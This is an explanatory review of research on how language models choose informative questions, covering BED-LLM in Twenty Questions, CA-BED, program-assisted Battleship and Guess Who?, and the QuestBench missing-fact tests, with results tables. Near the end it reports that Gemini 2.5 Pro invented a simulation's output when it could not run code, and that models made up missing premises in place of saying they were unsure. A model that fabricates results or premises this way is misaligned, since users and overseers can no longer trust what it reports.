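*An invented example. The last three columns are in bits.*

The program asks whether the animal is a mammal. A method that used only the entropy of the answer would score this question and "Is it cute?" equally, because the average probability of a "yes" is one half for both.

The example also shows how BED-LLM departs from Bayes' rule. If the answerer said the animal was cute, Bayes' rule would give the otter 37.5%, the penguin 32.5%, the beaver 22.5% and the crocodile 7.5%. BED-LLM drops the crocodile, because the probability of that answer for a crocodile, 0.15, is below the threshold, and gives the other three animals a third each.

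A list of 15 hypotheses is short, but the program only needs it to rank the questions. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, five questions ranked in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85.

### Three hundred hidden items

The researchers used 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, some common and some obscure (the animals include the zebra and the quokka). They tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. In the main experiments, a separate copy of the same model answered the questions, seeing only the hidden item and the current question. After each turn, the researchers took the questioner's best guess without telling it whether the guess was right. The success rate is the share of games in which the final guess, made after at most 20 questions, was correct.

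| Method | GPT-4o, animals | Six models, animals | Six models, celebrities | Six models, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 45 | 36 | 28 | 27 |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 62 | 44 | 41 | 34 |
| Full BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 74 | 52 |
| Unfiltered beliefs | 25 | 33 | 29 | 18 |
| Model picks the question by judgement | 70 | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Answer entropy in place of EIG | 88 | 76 | 55 | 42 |
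| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83 | 75 | 52 | 40 |
| Reversed factorisation | 70 | 61 | 39 | 28 |

*Success rates in percent, from Choudhury and colleagues. The last three columns are simple averages of their results for the six models.*

With GPT-4o on animals, the full method raised the success rate from 45% with prompting alone to 93%. Choudhury and colleagues report a mean gain of 37.4 percentage points, though the mean across the 18 combinations of model and item set in their main table is 40.4 points. The full method came first in all 18, and it kept its advantage when a different model answered the questions.

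Asking the model to write down its reasoning before each question narrowed the gap by about a third for GPT-4o on animals and by less than a quarter on average. These models had no built-in reasoning mode, so this result is weak evidence about models that do.

BED-LLM is slower than prompting alone, taking Qwen2.5-72B about two and a half hours rather than 26 minutes to play all 100 animal games. When the researchers let the model continue to 50 questions, the gap in success between the methods narrowed because most of them eventually solved the easier games.

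### Hypotheses that contradict the answers

Without the filter in step 2, the full method loses its advantage over prompting alone. GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, compared with 45% for prompting alone. Across all 18 combinations, the average success rate was 27% without the filter, 71% with it, and 30% for prompting alone.

In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the hidden person was male and associated with civil rights or social justice. It proposed 15 people, including James Baldwin, Malcolm X and Nelson Mandela. The list also included two women, Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, whom the filter removed.

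Errors like this distort the calculation that follows. With two women still on a list of 15, the question "Is the person male?" has an EIG of 0.57 bits, although the questioner already knows the answer. An exact calculation on a bad list can therefore favour a redundant question, and the model cannot use its own sense of the conversation to reject it.

The filter relies on the same model that proposed the two women. GPT-4o-mini can evidently recognize that Rosa Parks was not a man when the program checks her against one answer at a time, but it doesn't reliably apply all the answers together when generating names. According to Choudhury and colleagues, such contradictions become more common as the conversation gets longer, even with GPT-4o.

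Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. The program normally leaves out the conversation when it prompts the model to judge how likely an answer is. When they included it, the success rate fell in 13 of 15 combinations, for example from 84% to 70% for Qwen2.5-72B on celebrities. The extra context should have been harmless, but it made the model's small factual judgements less useful.

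The filter affects the final guess as well as the questions, because both depend on the questioner's beliefs. Choudhury and colleagues list prompting on its own as one of the methods that leave beliefs unfiltered. Prompting may therefore score lower partly because the model makes guesses that contradict the answers, even after asking questions good enough to identify the item.

### Choosing among the same questions

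To test how well the model chooses questions, the researchers kept the filtered hypotheses and the proposed questions but asked the model to pick the most informative one. GPT-4o found 70% of the animals this way, 25 points more than with prompting alone and 23 points less than with the full method, which calculates the information gain outside the model. The other models gained less from the supplied hypotheses and questions. The average over all 18 combinations was 39%, which is 8 points above prompting alone and 32 below the full method.

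Neither a good list of hypotheses nor a good list of questions was enough for these models. Estimating how evenly each of 15 questions divides about 15 names requires checking up to 225 question-name pairs, which the program does easily but a model can't do if it replies immediately.

The program can also use a simpler rule, asking the question that divides the list most evenly. With the same filter, this rule averaged 55%, 25 points above prompting alone, while the full method gained 40 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping a consistent list and counting, rather than from treating probabilities more precisely.

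The rest comes from allowing for uncertain answers. Replacing EIG with the entropy of the answer removes only the penalty for questions like "Is it cute?". For GPT-4o on animals, entropy did only 5 points worse, which could be chance in 100 games. But it did worse in all 18 combinations, by an average of 9 points for animals, 10 for things and 20 for celebrities. The effect is probably larger for celebrities because many natural questions about people, such as whether someone is controversial, have no firm answer even when one knows who the person is.

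### Two hundred guesses at a famous person

The last ablation changes how the program gets its probabilities. Calculating the EIG requires a probability for every combination of hypothesis and answer. BED-LLM assumes a hypothesis and asks the model for the answer ("if it is a penguin, is it a mammal?"). The reversed factorisation assumes an answer and asks the model for the hypothesis ("if it is a mammal, what is it?"). A perfectly consistent reasoner would give the same probabilities either way, but language models give different ones.

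The reversed route requires measuring uncertainty over names, where these models are badly overconfident. Choudhury and colleagues gave a model two rounds of questions and answers about a famous person and independently drew 200 guesses. The guesses were concentrated on a few prominent figures, such as Vincent van Gogh, although the model had been instructed to avoid the most famous people. If a questioner assigns 90% probability to van Gogh, its estimated uncertainty is low, so even a question that would separate hundreds of other painters appears almost uninformative.

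With the reversed factorisation, GPT-4o found 70% of the animals, and the average over all combinations was 42%. GPT-4o found only 26% of the things, compared with 34% with prompting alone. The calculation is also slow, taking more than 41 hours for the 100 animals with Qwen2.5-72B.

BED-LLM avoids the problem by asking for the hypotheses in one list, so that the model can condition on the names it has already given, and by weighting them equally, regardless of the model's confidence in each. Equal weights are crude, since a player guessing an animal will face a common one such as a dog more often than an obscure one such as a dugong. They do little harm in these games because each set includes many obscure items.

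Choudhury and colleagues also applied the method to people's tastes in films, and Grand and colleagues used a related calculation in Battleship.

### When one wrong answer removes the target

Choosing the most even split is close to an earlier method, *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which usually starts from a complete list of possibilities. For each candidate question, the model sorts the possibilities into non-overlapping "yes" and "no" groups, which treats every answer as certain. The method then simulates several further rounds of questions and answers, and asks the question with the highest expected total reward. Averaged over several models and three kinds of task (Twenty Questions, simplified medical diagnosis and troubleshooting), it raised the success rate by 38.1% compared with prompting alone.

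Strict sorting is risky because a single mistaken or debatable answer can permanently remove the right hypothesis. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the probability of hypotheses that conflict with an answer. Its program prompts the model to estimate how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, then softens the estimates so that an answer the model rates as impossible multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 0.3 instead of 0. The program looks two questions ahead and stops when one hypothesis reaches 80% probability. It needs a complete list of candidates, in this case 111 common animals, objects, places and foods.

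| Method | Success | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 57.7% | – |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 7.2 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, softened | 90.1% | 12.8 |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 12.8 |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 89.2% | 8.8 |

*Twenty Questions with DeepSeek-V3.2 as questioner and answerer, from Arnould and colleagues, who used their own version of Uncertainty of Thoughts.*

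Softening alone raised the older method from 60.4% to 90.1%, so tolerance of errors explains the improvement better than a finer choice of questions does. Softening requires more questions, however. Strict halving needs about seven questions for 111 items, and Uncertainty of Thoughts took about that many. If each wrong item keeps 30% of its weight whenever an answer contradicts it, and each question contradicts a random half of the wrong items, it takes about 14 questions to reach 80% probability on the correct item. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this increase because one answer can provide more than one bit of information.

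Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner, and asked it to name the item. It succeeded on 94.6% of the conversations produced by prompting alone, compared with 57.7% for the original questioner, and on 85.6% of CA-BED's conversations. The researchers suggest that prompting alone produces more direct guesses, which make the answer obvious once the answerer confirms them. Even so, most of the failed conversations evidently contained enough information for a stronger model to name the item, so this questioner's low success rate under prompting alone is poor evidence that its questions were uninformative.

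Huang and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they gave several models identical finished conversations. The stronger models identified the item more often. In their tests, which included GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, early questions removed most of the uncertainty, but later questions often removed little more once only similar candidates were left.

### Repeating the experiment with newer models

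In the most direct repeat of the BED-LLM experiment, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors*) rebuilt the method and ran it on three open models from 2026 that can reason before they reply: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. They compared it with a single prompt that had each model do every step in its reasoning: list up to ten animals that fit the answers, think of up to ten questions, calculate each question's expected information gain and ask the best one. Across 40 hidden animals, the prompt matched BED-LLM throughout the game and did better at some points.

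They also tested the step that had failed most clearly in the 2024 models. Each model rated how well every animal on its list fitted the whole conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with the belief implied by the model's own probabilities for the separate answers, so a model was not penalized for being consistently wrong about an animal. Without reasoning, the two soon diverged in all five models tested, and the models ended with over 30 percentage points less probability on the right animal than a player that updated exactly. With reasoning on, the three newer models were far more consistent, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

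This suggests that the 2024 models failed largely because they had to combine many small judgements without working through them. But the repeat covers only animals, where answers are usually clear, and 40 games may be too few to detect a difference of several points. The prompt also spells out the method, so the result does not show that these models would choose questions this well if they were only asked to play.

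Calculating the information gain outside the model still helps some recent models a great deal. When Arnould and colleagues repeated their test with two small models from 2026, CA-BED raised GPT-5.4-nano from 28.8% to 82.0% and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite from 61.3% to 82.9%. Unlike Filbry and colleagues' prompt, their plain prompt did not spell out a procedure, which may explain part of the difference.

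BED-LLM sometimes does badly with other small models. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, ran it on an older model, Qwen2.5-14B. It did better than prompting alone on plants but much worse on animals. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, used Gemma-4-E4B, a small 2026 model. BED-LLM did only modestly better than the model with reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning. Reasoning lowered this model's success in all four categories, so the recovery that Filbry and colleagues saw in larger models does not extend to every model that can reason.

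Kriz and colleagues suspect that BED-LLM does poorly here because its calculations all depend on the small model's own hypotheses and answer probabilities. They avoided this by moving the calculation into training. A program scored the model's practice questions by their EIG over a fixed list of 200 animals, using answer probabilities from GPT-5, and rewarded the reasoning that led to high scores. The trained model beat BED-LLM in most categories, including some it had not trained on, and took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM.

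The list used in training matters as much as the list used in play. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on 100 mammals only, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward, because the answer was the same for every animal on the list. In games that could involve any animal, this model did much worse on non-mammals than one trained on 100 varied animals, and it also did worse on mammals.

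## Battleship: deciding when to ask and when to act

In Twenty Questions, a player can only ask a question or guess the answer. Other tasks also allow actions that reveal information. A doctor, for example, can order another test or start a treatment and see whether it works. Grand and colleagues studied this choice with a version of Battleship in which the player can ask a question or fire a shot on every turn.

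### The game

The board is an 8-by-8 grid of tiles that hides four ships, each two to five tiles long. The two players are on the same team. The questioner (the "Captain") knows the ships' lengths but sees only the tiles uncovered so far. The answerer (the "Spotter") sees the whole board but may reply only "yes" or "no". The questioner can ask at most 15 questions and fire at most 40 shots, and each shot uncovers one tile. The game ends when all the ships are sunk or the shots run out.

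Earlier Battleship experiments, including *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) by the same group, studied single questions, including open-ended ones, about half-played boards. "What is the top-left corner of the red ship?" can yield much more than one bit, and a player could even ask for the coordinates of every ship. The yes/no rule prevents this, so a player has to combine questions with shots.

The targeting score rewards players for finding the ships without wasting shots. If P is the share of shots that hit and R is the share of ship tiles found, the score is 2PR / (P + R). For example, if the ships cover 13 tiles, about the average here, a player who sinks them all in 26 shots has P = 0.5 and R = 1, and scores 0.67. Questions do not count as shots, so they do not lower the score.

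### Turning a question into a program

There are about a billion possible boards, which would be 30 bits of uncertainty if all were equally likely. Running every question on every board would take too long, so the researchers' program keeps a sample of boards, each with a weight. It handles a question in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a Python function that takes a board and returns true or false. For "Does row F contain any part of a ship?", the function checks the eight tiles of row F. It also receives the questioner's view of the board, because some questions ask about ships that are still undiscovered.
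2. The program runs the function on all the sampled boards. The weighted share that returns true is the probability of a "yes".
3. It calculates the question's expected information gain (EIG) with the formula for unreliable answers, assuming that 10% of answers are wrong. The maximum is then 0.53 bits.
4. After the reply, it multiplies the weight of each board that agrees with the reply by 0.9 and that of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights.

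Unlike in BED-LLM, the language model never has to estimate how likely an answer is. It only has to translate the question into code correctly, and it sometimes fails. In one example from Grand and colleagues, the function for a question about row E checks column 5. In another, a player who has asked about horizontal ships follows up with "is it in either row c or e?", but the function only checks whether any horizontal ship is left. In such cases the program would score a different question from the one the player asked. The assumed error rate is meant to cover these mistakes as well as the answerer's.

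### How people played

The researchers recruited 42 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair played six games, swapping roles, for a total of 126 games on 18 boards. Players earned a bonus of 20 cents per hit, less 10 cents per miss.

The researchers then worked out the correct answer to each question and dropped questions that had no yes/no answer or whose answer they disagreed on. People had answered 92.5% of the remaining 931 questions correctly. About 41% of the questions were vague or ambiguous, or depended on earlier turns, and people got 91.9% of these right. None of the 15 language models tested as answerers did as well on these harder questions. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, with 90.0% when it wrote a program to find the answer. Several models beat people on all 931 questions taken together, including GPT-5 with 94.0%, so the researchers used GPT-5 as the answerer in all the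 games that models played.

People averaged 8.2 questions per game, with a mean EIG of 0.35 bits, about two thirds of the maximum. For example, "Is orange vert?" had an EIG of 0.52 bits, while "one in the bottom left corner?" had an EIG of only 0.12. Pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), but this may be because more motivated pairs both asked more questions and aimed more carefully.

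People needed 28.3 shots per game and scored 0.615. A simple program that asks no questions and always shoots at the tile most likely to hold a ship, given the earlier shots, needed 28.8 shots and scored 0.614. The people's eight questions therefore only made up for their less accurate choice of shots.

### Three calculations

Grand and colleagues tested three models as questioners: GPT-4o from 2024, and Llama-4-Scout and GPT-5 from 2025. Only GPT-5 has built-in reasoning. Each model played alone and with some of its decisions handed to the program:

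- **Questions:** the model proposes up to ten questions, and the program asks the one with the highest EIG.
- **Shots:** the program shoots at the tile that holds a ship in the largest weighted share of the sampled boards.
- **Timing:** the program decides whether to ask or shoot by comparing the chance of a hit now with the chance of a hit after one more question.

The timing calculation works because the best target may depend on the answer. Suppose the best tile has a 40% chance of holding a ship, and the best question is equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no". After a "yes", the best tile would have a 60% chance, and after a "no", a different tile would be best, with 36%. The average is 48%. The program multiplies this by a discount of 0.95, which gives 45.6%, and asks because that is more than 40%. Extra information cannot lower the expected chance that the best tile holds a ship, so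 without the discount, asking would never look worse than shooting. The discount makes the program ask only if a question raises that chance by more than about a twentieth of its current value.

Each combination played 54 games, three on each of the 18 boards that people had used. The researchers did not test the timing calculation with GPT-5 because of the cost.

| Questioner | Questions | EIG | Redundant | Shots | Targeting score | Wins against people |
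|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.35 | 2.8% | 28.3 | 0.615 | – |
| Program that never asks | 0 | – | – | 28.8 | 0.614 | 46% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 14.9 | 0.24 | 18.5% | 30.4 | 0.367 | 8% |
| + questions | 14.8 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 29.4 | 0.393 | 11% |
| + shots | 14.3 | 0.27 | 14.6% | 24.9 | 0.685 | 62% |
| + questions and shots | 13.9 | 0.48 | 0.1% | 21.7 | 0.741 | 78% |
| + all three | 15.0 | 0.49 | 0% | 21.0 | 0.764 | 83% |
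| GPT-4o alone | 14.1 | 0.30 | 14.6% | 36.6 | 0.450 | 20% |
| + questions | 14.3 | 0.48 | 1.2% | 36.4 | 0.471 | 20% |
| + shots | 12.0 | 0.35 | 6.2% | 22.4 | 0.727 | 75% |
| + questions and shots | 11.6 | 0.50 | 0.3% | 21.1 | 0.753 | 81% |
| + all three | 15.0 | 0.51 | 0% | 20.1 | 0.782 | 82% |
| GPT-5 alone | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 22.8 | 0.716 | 74% |
| + questions | 7.7 | 0.50 | 0% | 23.8 | 0.698 | 65% |
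| + shots | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0% | 23.3 | 0.708 | 70% |
| + questions and shots | 7.2 | 0.50 | 0% | 22.4 | 0.722 | 76% |

*Averages from Grand and colleagues. EIG is in bits per question. A win means sinking all the ships in fewer shots than the opponent on the same board, with the targeting score as tiebreaker.*

Playing alone, the two weaker models often asked redundant questions. In one game, Llama-4-Scout asked whether row A contained a ship when the answer was already clear. Choosing from several proposed questions almost eliminated these redundant questions. The weaker models also used nearly all of their 15 questions, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later in the game.

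Llama-4-Scout found only 63% of the ship tiles, so its average of 30.4 shots per game doesn't mean it won quickly. Under the rules, a game with ships still afloat lasts 40 shots, so either some of its games stopped early or the count leaves out some wasted shots.

### Better questions barely improve the score

Having the program pick the questions nearly doubled Llama-4-Scout's average EIG, but it raised the model's targeting score by only 0.026 and GPT-4o's by 0.021. Having the program pick the shots raised Llama-4-Scout's targeting score by 0.318 and GPT-4o's by 0.277.

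Grand and colleagues suggest that weaker models may be unable to turn what they learn into accurate shots. The total information gained from questions supports this. Multiplying the number of questions by their average EIG gives about 2.9 bits per game for people, 3.6 for Llama-4-Scout alone and 7.0 for Llama-4-Scout with calculated questions. By this measure, Llama-4-Scout learned more from its questions than people did, yet it played far worse.

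But most of Llama-4-Scout's gain from calculated shots does not depend on the answers. The program that never asks scores 0.614, 0.247 more than Llama-4-Scout. Adding the model's own questions to calculated shots raises the score by another 0.071, picking the best of its proposed questions adds 0.056, and better timing adds 0.023. For GPT-4o, the four gains, in the same order, are 0.164, 0.113, 0.026 and 0.029. The largest weakness of both models was therefore shooting at tiles that the visible board already made unlikely. GPT-4o lost 85% of its matched games against the program that never asks. The experiment did not include a condition in which the models played without questions, so it does not show how much they gain from the answers.

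### The same models in Guess Who?

The researchers repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, a game in which the player identifies one character from a list of descriptions. They extended the list to 100 characters and allowed eight questions followed by a single guess, so the player didn't have to decide when to ask. GPT-5 answered the questions. To calculate a question's EIG, a language model sorted the characters into "yes" and "no" instead of a Python function.

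| Method | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 62% |
| + questions | 45% | 73% |
| + final guess | 55% | 67% |
| + both | 72% | 90% |

*Success rates in Guess Who?, from Grand and colleagues, with 60 games per condition.*

Better questions help much more here than in Battleship, adding 15 points for Llama-4-Scout and 11 for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that a model can check an answer against written descriptions, which is easier than working out where ships fit on a grid. GPT-4o's gain from a calculated guess is only three games and could be due to chance.

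Redundant questions almost disappear too. They made up 0.6% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and none of GPT-4o's, compared with 18.5% and 14.6% in Battleship. The models can therefore avoid redundant questions when the possibilities are easier to keep track of, so their rates in Battleship reflect how well they read a board as much as how well they choose questions.

The scores in bits probably understate how much these questions revealed. If GPT-5 had given the wrong answer 10% of the time, eight answers could have provided at most 4.2 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 100 characters. No player could have succeeded in more than about 76% of games on average at that error rate, so GPT-5 probably made fewer errors than the calculation assumes.

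### Why GPT-5 gains so little

Using calculated questions and shots changed GPT-5's targeting score by between −0.018 and +0.006, which could be chance in 54 games. GPT-5's own questions already reached 89% of the maximum EIG, which left little room for improvement. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already do something like these calculations when it reasons.

GPT-5 still scored lower than GPT-4o with the same help, 0.722 against 0.753. The program picked the shots for both models, and their questions had practically the same average EIG. The main remaining difference is that GPT-4o asked 11.6 questions per game and GPT-5 only 7.2. The game doesn't penalize questions, so leaving half of the allowed ones unused wastes information. GPT-5 never got the timing calculation, which would have made it ask more. The researchers instead think people and GPT-5 asked fewer questions because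 strong players get more out of each one.

### What if questions had a price?

With all three calculations, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games, but it asked 15 questions per game while GPT-5 asked eight. It took 1.8 fewer shots but asked seven more questions, so its advantage would disappear if each question counted as more than about a quarter of a shot. If a question counted as a full shot, the program that never asks would beat every player in the table, with a total of 28.8 compared with 30.8 for GPT-5 and 36.0 for Llama-4-Scout with all three calculations. Players would presumably ask fewer questions under such a rule, but a ranking that ignores the number of questions does not show which would adapt best.

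Outside games, questions usually take up someone's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that weighs how much an answer is expected to improve the decision against the burden on the user. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in tests on Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Its largest advantage, 1.36 points of utility, came when questions placed a high burden on the user.

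Models do not reliably make this trade-off by themselves. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) finds that agents fail to explore optimally even in simple settings, both when only prompted and after reinforcement learning. The paper gives agents an explicit estimate of what they do not know, which improved the balance between cost and performance.

The Battleship program first finds the question that reveals most about the whole board and only then checks whether the answer would help with the next shot, so it can pass over a less informative question that would help more. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test that instead scores questions by their effect on the decision. An agent has to make a plan while another party holds some of the facts, and an optimization program calculates how much worse the plan could be if a fact stays unknown. Control cases contain hidden facts that don't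 change the best plan.

### What "superhuman" means here

Grand and colleagues describe the weaker models as superhuman when they have full help. With that help, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 83%. Its 54 games cost $1.44, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5 without help.

The people were paid online participants who had a tutorial and needed no experience with the game. They did no better than a program that asks nothing, and they left almost half of their free questions unused. Valerio Pepe, one of the paper's two lead authors, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026) that expert players are still hard for any model to beat. The models also had a more reliable answerer. GPT-5 was right on 98% of questions that needed no context, while people were right on 93%.

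People also had to judge whether to trust their partner. In one game, a questioner asked whether the orange ship was vertical. The answerer falsely said yes, and the questioner's next shot hit the green ship. In another, a questioner who kept missing after a "yes" wrote "you lied....". The program assumes every answerer is wrong 10% of the time. It cannot learn that one partner is more careful than another, or that a partner is trying to help by giving an answer that isn't strictly true. The linguist Robert Hawkins, who was not involved in the work, told MIT EECS that the real bottleneck is the reasoning needed to make the most of people's answers.

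With all three calculations switched on, the questioning model only proposes questions, and the program evaluates them, decides when to ask and picks every shot. The researchers did not test a program that takes its questions from a fixed list, such as one for each row, column and tile, so it is unclear how much the model's proposals contribute. The result is therefore better evidence for the method than for Llama-4-Scout's ability to ask informative questions.

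The method also needs a simulator that can produce possible boards. The researchers were able to write one by hand because the rules of Battleship determine exactly which boards are allowed. In chemistry or medicine, nobody has such a complete list of possibilities. As Yuanqi Du, a researcher in AI for chemistry, said in Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better*, "Understanding the whole hypothesis space you're searching, that's the hardest part."

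Newer models may be able to write part of the simulator themselves. Filbry and colleagues invented sets of eight protein classes and six possible experiments, and asked models to update the probability of each class after every result. The harder version has no exact formula, so the probabilities have to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it made up the simulation's output. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and did as well at identifying the proteins as a player that used the correct probabilities. However, the prompt had already listed the possible classes and described how each experiment behaves, so the model did not have to work these out.

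## Finding the missing fact in a logic, maths or medical problem

The rules of a logic puzzle or a school maths problem determine exactly which facts would settle the answer. An experimenter can therefore remove a fact and check whether the model asks for it, without simulating the possibilities or assuming what the model believed.

### Variables, constraints and a target

Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use this example to show how to write such a problem as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has four parts:

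- **Variables:** the eggs at the start (x₀), the eggs eaten (x₁) and the eggs left (y).
- **Constraints:** y = x₀ − x₁.
- **Known values:** x₁ = 1.
- **Target:** y.

Many values of y fit what is known, so this problem is underspecified. Asking for x₀ settles it, while asking for x₁ is redundant. An ambiguous problem, by contrast, can be read in more than one way. If Alice's eggs "increase by 200%", people may disagree about whether she ends up with two or three times as many. Requests from real users can be both underspecified and ambiguous.

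A set of variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values are. The smallest such set is the minimal sufficient set, and its size, k, is the number of missing facts, which is 1 in the problem about Janet's eggs.

An example adapted from Huang and colleagues has more missing facts. An unidentified animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The questioner may ask only about gills, eggs and feathers. In this example, the shark belongs to an egg-laying species.

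| | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | yes | no |
| Dolphin | no | no | no |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Turtle | no | yes | no |

No two of these traits are enough to tell all four animals apart. Gills and eggs, for instance, leave the penguin and the turtle looking the same. So k is 3, but that is the worst case. Gills alone identify the shark, not laying eggs identifies the dolphin, and feathers identify the penguin. Only the turtle needs all three answers. (Huang and colleagues give the penguin as the animal that needs all three, which is a slip.)

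Each trait separates one animal from the other three, so if the animals are equally likely, every first question has an expected information gain of 0.81 bits. A questioner who stops as soon as the answer is certain needs 2.25 questions on average, whatever the order. Scoring by sufficiency does not use these probabilities, only whether the questioner asked about the right variables and whether the answers determined the target.

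### QuestBench: one missing fact

In QuestBench, the model sees a problem that needs at most one more fact and has to pick the right question. The problems come from four domains:

- **Logic:** rules about an imaginary person called Alice. Suppose that anyone jittery and strange is stubborn, and that anyone stubborn and smart is strange. Alice is jittery and smart. Is she stubborn? The right question is whether she is strange, because a "yes" makes her stubborn by the first rule and a "no" rules it out by the second.
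- **Planning:** blocks that have to be stacked in a certain way. Part of the starting arrangement is unknown, and the model must find the fact that determines the shortest plan. In some problems the shortest plan is the same in any case, and the right choice is "No questions needed".
- **Maths in words:** school problems from which human annotators removed a necessary number.
- **Maths in equations:** the same kind of problem written as equations.

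Li and colleagues measure difficulty in four ways: the number of variables, the number of constraints, the number of steps a search must go back from the target, and the average number of random guesses needed to find a correct question. If s of the n options are correct, that average is (n + 1) / (s + 1).

| Questioner | Equations | Maths in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98% | 91% | 50% | 42% |
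| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 97% | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 91% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 87% | 27% | 24% |
| Search program, 5 steps deep | 100% | 100% | 81% | 27% |
| Search program, 10 steps deep | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 94% |

*Share of problems in which the questioner picked a correct question, from Li and colleagues, who ran the tests between June 2024 and March 2025. The models received no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step.*

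The maths problems have 3.5 variables on average, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. The planning problems also have fewer correct options. Based on the averages, a random pick would be right roughly one time in seven in logic and one in thirty in planning, so o1-preview's 42% in planning is further above chance than its 50% in logic. Telling the models to reason step by step raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in planning from 8% to 34% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24% to 16%.

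Li and colleagues also looked for evidence of how the models find their questions. o1-preview did worse on logic problems that required a deeper search (a rank correlation of −0.23), but depth made no difference in planning (0.01). The researchers suggest that models do something like a backward search in logic but not in planning. The strongest correlations were with the expected number of random guesses needed to find a correct option, at −0.41 in logic and −0.54 in planning. These correlations are weak evidence about strategy, because any model that is partly guessing does better when more of the options are correct.

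### Solving a problem and seeing what it lacks

Li and colleagues tested whether the models picked wrong questions because the problems were too hard for them even when complete. They put a missing fact back, asked the models to solve the problems, and rescored the question-picking only on problems that a model had solved at least once. In logic, the scores hardly changed, with GPT-4o staying at 27%.

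But this filter removed almost no problems. A complete logic problem has a yes/no answer, and most problems came in several complete versions, so a model could pass the filter by guessing. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, answered 51% of the complete problems correctly, which is about chance, yet 1,101 of its 1,150 problems passed. GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning answered 52% correctly, and all 1,150 of its problems passed.

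The planning result is more convincing, because it is hard to produce a working plan by luck. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 5,176 of the 7,500 planning problems in at least one complete version. It picked the right question in 43% of these, compared with 34% of all problems. Some of the remaining failures may have another cause, because any working plan counted as a solution, but the right question depends on which plan is shortest.

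The gap is clearer in newer models. Huang and colleagues extended the logic problems and tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026. It solved every problem when it had all the facts. When it was told that exactly one fact was missing, it named the right fact in only 47% of the problems. Solving a complete problem takes one line of reasoning from the facts to the answer, but finding a missing fact means checking, for each candidate fact, what would follow from each possible reply.

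### Noticing that something is missing

QuestBench also includes a test in which the model can either solve the problem or answer "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered "not sure" in 1.4% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6% and GPT-4o in 0.7%. The models mostly produced a plan anyway. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes the same failure in maths, where models invent the missing premise and carry on. The paper introduces a training method that penalizes a model for noticing the gap late.

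The models that Huang and colleagues tested look much better at this. When asked how many more facts a logic problem needed, they answered "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete problems. However, the question suggests that facts may be missing, and all the problems in this test were incomplete, so a model that called every problem incomplete would have scored perfectly. In the main experiment, the prompt even included a reminder that the facts were insufficient. When the reminder was removed, the share of logic problems in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, gathered enough facts fell by 14 percentage points, but there was no measurable effect on GPT-5-mini.

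Performance also depends on the kind of gap in the problem. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests models on 274 maths, logic and everyday word problems with missing or conflicting premises. Several models did better when a number was missing than when a condition was shortened or a qualifier was altered, and none was strong on all six kinds of gap. QuestBench and its extension test only one kind, a missing value for a variable.

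### Why a correct answer proves little

Many tests of how models ask questions check only the final answer. In MediQ, a medical test from 2024, a model can ask about a patient before choosing among possible answers. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B Thinking only the opening description and did not let it ask anything, it chose correctly in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the test set. With the full case history, it chose correctly in 86% to 91%. A model that scores 65% after asking questions may therefore have learned nothing from them.

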